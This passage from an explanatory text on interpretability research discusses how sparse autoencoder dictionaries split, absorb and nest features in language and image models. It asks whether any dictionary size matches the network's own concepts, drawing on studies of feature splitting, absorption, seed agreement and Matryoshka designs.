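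The training objective can affect how a dictionary treats a word's senses even when the dictionary's size stays the same. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) trained a second, smaller SAE to reconstruct the first one's feature directions, and penalised the first for directions that were easy to reconstruct from shared parts. In Gemma 2 9B, an ordinary SAE had one feature for "cookies" in both recipes and web browsers. The penalised SAE, with the same number of features, had one for the baking sense and two for the web sense.

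Levinson chose these examples to illustrate the method, but its average benefit was modest. In GPT-2 large, where training was more complete, a score for how well descriptions fit the features rose from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale from −1 to 1. Separating senses didn't always make the features easier to describe. The ordinary SAE's feature for "too" covered both "too hot" and "me too" and scored 0.73, while the two features that replaced it scored 0.68 and 0.17.

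## Whether the number of concepts depends on the size of the dictionary

Levinson's method divided the feature for "too" without enlarging the dictionary. More often, features divide because researchers allow an SAE to learn more of them. Going from 32,000 to 128,000 features barely changed the share of features that responded to a word regardless of its sense, but larger dictionaries tend to contain narrower features. If this narrowing has no natural end, the number of concepts an SAE finds may depend more on the SAE than on the network.

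### How one feature becomes many

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on the same layer of their small language model. With 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. With 4,096 features, three did. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third responded mainly to strings that decode into ordinary text, a pattern the team didn't notice at first. With 16,384 features, many more responded to base64. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting.

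A small dictionary has to use its features where they most reduce the training objective, so it covers all base64 text with one direction that roughly fits every example. A larger dictionary has enough features to give each kind of base64 text its own direction. These directions lie close to the small dictionary's single direction, but each fits its own examples better.

The split between letters and digits also matches a difference in the model's predictions. Two digits in a row usually form a single token, so another digit rarely follows a single-digit token, and the digit feature promotes digits much less than the letter feature does. The model uses this distinction even though few people would have listed "single digit in base64" as a concept.

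Templeton and colleagues saw the same splitting on a larger scale. A "San Francisco" feature in their SAE with 1 million features became two features in the SAE with 4 million and eleven in the one with 34 million. The two larger SAEs also had new features that did not come from splitting, such as a group of earthquake features with no nearby counterpart in the smallest SAE. This fits the team's finding that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries.

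Bricken and colleagues considered two explanations of feature splitting. The network may have a fixed set of true features, which an unlimited dictionary would recover and a smaller one summarises. Alternatively, some of the network's variables may be continuous and have no finite list of parts. In that case, they wrote, finding the "correct number of features" may "not be well-posed".

### Splitting without end

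A circle shows how splitting can continue indefinitely. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features that learned to reconstruct points on a circle. Each feature responds to one arc, and the arcs get narrower as the number of features increases.

The sparsity penalty favours this. Suppose an SAE has $N$ evenly spaced directions of length 1, and a point on a circle of radius 1 lies halfway between two of them. Reconstructing the point takes both directions, with a total strength of

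$$\frac{1}{\cos(\pi/N)} ,$$

which is 1.41 for 4 features, 1.08 for 8 and 1.01 for 24. Each increase saves less than the one before, but the saving never stops. The circle doesn't have 4, 8 or 24 parts.

The same holds for any activation $x$ that an SAE reconstructs perfectly. Every direction $d_i$ has length 1, so

$$\lVert x - b \rVert = \Big\lVert \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert \le \sum_i f_i(x) .$$

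The total strength can't be smaller than the length of $x - b$, and it reaches this minimum only if every active feature points in exactly the same direction as $x - b$. With an unlimited dictionary, the total strength is therefore lowest when every direction in which an activation points has its own feature, which in practice means about one feature per data point.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) mention the limiting case of an infinitely large SAE that uses one feature at a time. It could reconstruct everything perfectly, but it would have no structure and be of no interest. It would resemble Funes's number system, which had a new name for every number.

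Real SAEs are far from this limit. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations and found that larger dictionaries generally did better on several tests, including how well a single feature could predict a known property of the text. The limiting case shows that researchers can't use the training objective to decide when a dictionary is large enough, but given these results, it isn't an argument against large dictionaries.

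### When a specific feature silences a general one

Splitting can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied features for the first letters of words and found one SAE with separate features for lowercase and capital L. A researcher who wants "starts with L" can use both.

Chanin and colleagues also found a kind of splitting that is harder to notice. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, one feature seemed to represent "starts with S". It responded to most words that start with S, but not to "short", where a feature for that word responded instead. They call this feature absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

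The researchers checked this by intervening on the model. They had used a classifier to find a direction for "starts with S". The "short" feature's cosine similarity with that direction was only about a fifth of the main feature's, but on the word "short" it was about five times as strong as the main feature usually was, so it supplied about as much of the direction. Removing the "short" feature made the model much worse at identifying the word's first letter. When they first took the "starts with S" part out of the feature, removing the rest had no significant effect.

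A small calculation shows why training favours absorption. Let $s$ stand for "starts with S" and $t$ for everything else about "short", as perpendicular directions of length 1. Other words that start with S have the activation $s$ (ignoring whatever else is specific to them), and "short" has $s + t$. Two dictionaries can reconstruct both perfectly:

| | Direction of the "short" feature | Strength of "starts with S" on "short" | Strength of "short" on "short" | Total |
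|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | $t$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| With absorption | $(s+t)/\sqrt2$ | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

If 50 of every 1,000 words starting with S are "short", the total over all 1,000 falls from 1,050 to about 1,021. In Chanin and colleagues' own proof, directions can have any length, which makes the reduction larger. In both versions, absorption lowers the total whenever a specific variable appears only together with a more general one.

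They confirmed this with artificial data built from four known variables. When the variables were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one variable appeared only alongside another, more general one, the feature for the general variable stopped responding in those cases. Absorption also occurred in every SAE they tested on real language models and was more common in larger and sparser SAEs.

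Similarly, in English, the word "pork" keeps people from using "pig" for the meat. But English speakers know that pork comes from pigs, whereas someone who relies on a feature for deception may not know that it doesn't activate on certain kinds of deception, or which other features do. A feature is also hard to call one concept if its most accurate description is "starts with S, except for 'short' and some other words".

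### Complete and indivisible lists

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough SAE would find the network's true features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units divides into smaller parts).

Stitching tests completeness by moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a feature reduces the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already covered that information and the added feature duplicates it. In that case, stitching swaps the feature with its nearest equivalents in the smaller SAE instead.

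Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features. Of the 1,536 features in the second smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding all 657 to the smallest SAE cut its error by almost 10%. Larger SAEs also added new features in the later size increases that the team examined, as did the larger of two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. A small dictionary is therefore incomplete as well as coarse. These results don't rule out a complete dictionary at some larger size, and the team didn't test SAEs as large as Anthropic's.

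To test whether features are atomic, they trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, as Levinson later did. This "meta-SAE" used about four of its 2,304 features to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions in an SAE for GPT-2 small. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The parts of a feature for the Android operating system included mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

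The meta-SAE accounted for 55% of the variance in the directions. In another test, a language model given only the descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which suggests that large dictionaries often combine features that small ones keep separate.

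This is good evidence that many features have interpretable parts, but weaker evidence that the network builds its concepts from those parts. The parts of the Einstein feature would describe several other German-speaking physicists almost as well. The information that distinguishes Einstein from them may be in the 45% of the variance that the meta-SAE missed. The multiple-choice test wouldn't reveal this, because the four wrong options were random features, not other physicists. A feature can also point partly towards "scientist" because the two concepts have similar effects on the model's predictions, even if the network never combines "scientist" with anything to represent Einstein.

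### Whether two dictionaries agree

If SAEs found a unique set of features, training a second SAE on the same data from a different random starting point should produce the same set. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired up the features of two such SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted two paired features as shared if the weights that detect them had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their directions did too.

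SAEs with about 32,000 features for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, while SAEs with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Many of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its nearest partner in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, often in languages other than English.

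Leask and colleagues got a very different result for GPT-2 small, where 94% of features had a close match in another SAE of the same size. Much of the difference probably comes from the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose mainly used TopK SAEs, and they found more agreement between ReLU SAEs, the type Leask and colleagues used. Paulo and Belrose also used larger dictionaries and a stricter definition of a match.

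Disagreement between SAEs alone doesn't show that there are no true features to find. Two birdwatchers who each list 100 of a region's 1,000 species may have few species in common, even though all the species are real. But their lists should agree more as they get longer, and Paulo and Belrose found less agreement between larger SAEs. The comparison could still hold if larger dictionaries mostly add very rare concepts, since there are many of these to choose from.

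A later study suggests that the disagreement mostly concerns features that matter little. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare patterns in the surface form of the text.

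The unstable features weren't just noise either. In this part of the network, groups of them reflected the same small regions of activation space in every SAE, but each SAE divided those regions into different features.

### Lumpers and splitters

Lexicographers have long had the same disagreement about words. "Lumpers" prefer a few broad senses, and "splitters" prefer many narrow ones. A lumper might give "paint" a single sense that covers portraits, road stripes and make-up, while a splitter would list three. Neither is wrong, just as a pocket dictionary isn't wrong for listing fewer senses than a larger one. Kilgarriff's observation that more text yields more senses resembles what Templeton and colleagues found about rare concepts. Paulo and Belrose take a similar view of SAEs, describing the search for features as a search for useful ways to divide activation space, where each piece can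 be divided again.

The analogy is limited because lexicographers compare meanings, while an SAE is trained only to reduce reconstruction error and total activation strength. An SAE can learn a feature for words that start with S that leaves out "short", an exception no lexicographer who lumps senses together would make.

More importantly, researchers can intervene on a network, whereas psychologists can't delete the road-painting sense of "paint" from a speaker's mind to find out whether the portrait sense survives, and have to rely on indirect evidence such as response times. Chanin and colleagues could remove part of a feature and see what the model could no longer do. Their result favours the lumper, because the model relied on the same "starts with S" direction for "short" as for other words, so the exception was in the SAE's dictionary, not in the network. The experiment covers only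 one task, and it works only in the earlier layers, because by the later layers the model has already copied the letter to another position in the text. But it shows that intervening on a network can give researchers a reason to prefer one division over another.

### Keeping several grains at once

Another reply is that a dictionary can have more than one level of detail. Printed dictionaries often number a broad sense 1 and list narrower ones under it as 1a and 1b, and some SAEs have a similar structure.

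The best-known design is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. In one version, the first 1,000 features (for example) have to reconstruct each activation by themselves, then the first 4,000, and then the whole dictionary. Training adds up the errors,

$$\sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features. This discourages absorption. If "starts with S" is among the first 1,000 features and "short" isn't, the general feature has to respond to the word "short", or the smallest dictionary will reconstruct it badly. Another version keeps the dictionary the same size and varies how many features may be active at once.

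Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared six kinds of SAE trained on representations of images. In a good hierarchy, a feature for tennis rackets should be more specific than its "parent", a feature for tennis, and the parent should be active whenever the racket feature is. For most of the SAEs, the researchers built the hierarchy afterwards by linking features that met the second condition often enough. These are the results for four of them on the image model CLIP:

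| Type of SAE | Features in the hierarchy | Features at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 2,120 | 80 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionary sizes | 1,012 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested numbers of active features | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| Hierarchy built into the design | 6,137 | 0 |

Even in the ordinary SAE, many features formed sensible groups, so some hierarchy appears without being designed. But only the second Matryoshka version produced many features below the second level. The built-in hierarchy included every feature, but its child features tended to be more abstract than their parents or had no clear interpretation. Both Matryoshka versions reduced absorption, though a milder form remained, in which a parent feature grew weaker as its children grew stronger.

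One of the hierarchies placed chickens under birds, and roosters, hens and eggs under chickens. It also classed angels as birds, presumably because of their wings. Another had a general feature for "pool", with swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards below it. CLIP learned from images paired with text, so it had apparently grouped unrelated things because they share a word. Someone using this hierarchy to count concepts would have counted a homonym as a general category.

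With nested dictionaries, researchers therefore don't have to choose one grain for every purpose, but they still can't tell which grains the network uses. The designer still chooses the number and size of the levels. Grandien and colleagues tested only images. They suggest that a less sparse SAE with a consistent hierarchy might be more useful than a sparser one without it.

### What would show that a grain is the network's own

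Interventions could provide the missing evidence. Suppose one of the eleven San Francisco features responds to the city's tourist sights and another to its local politics. A researcher could replace the tourist feature with the politics feature at the same strength, leave the rest of the activation unchanged, and see what the model predicts. If such swaps never changed the predictions, the split would be finer than any distinction the network uses. If the model began to write about elections instead of cable cars, a single San Francisco feature would be too coarse.

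There would be good reason to treat a grain as the network's own if merging its features made the effects of interventions harder to predict, and dividing them further didn't make those effects easier to predict. This adds a condition about merging to the earlier one about division. If such a grain existed, predictions would improve as dictionaries grew, then level off at some size, even though the training objective kept falling. SAEs trained with different seeds should also learn the same features.

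Such tests have to allow for features that combine others. One of Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionaries has over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics. The network might have a separate variable for "the" in physics, or it might add a general variable for "the" to one for physics, and the SAE might merge the two to reduce total activation. A researcher could activate the two general directions together and compare the effect with that of the narrow feature. If both made words like "Lagrangian" equally likely, the narrow feature would be unnecessary. Bricken and colleagues expected some of the narrow features to be real, because a separate variable allows sharper predictions than a sum does.

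The results could also differ from one part of a network to another. For days of the week, predictions would probably stop improving at seven features, because Llama treats the days as separate states. For the number of characters in a line, predictions might keep improving slightly each time the range was divided among more features. No single dictionary size would then suit the whole network, even if many of its variables had a natural number of features.
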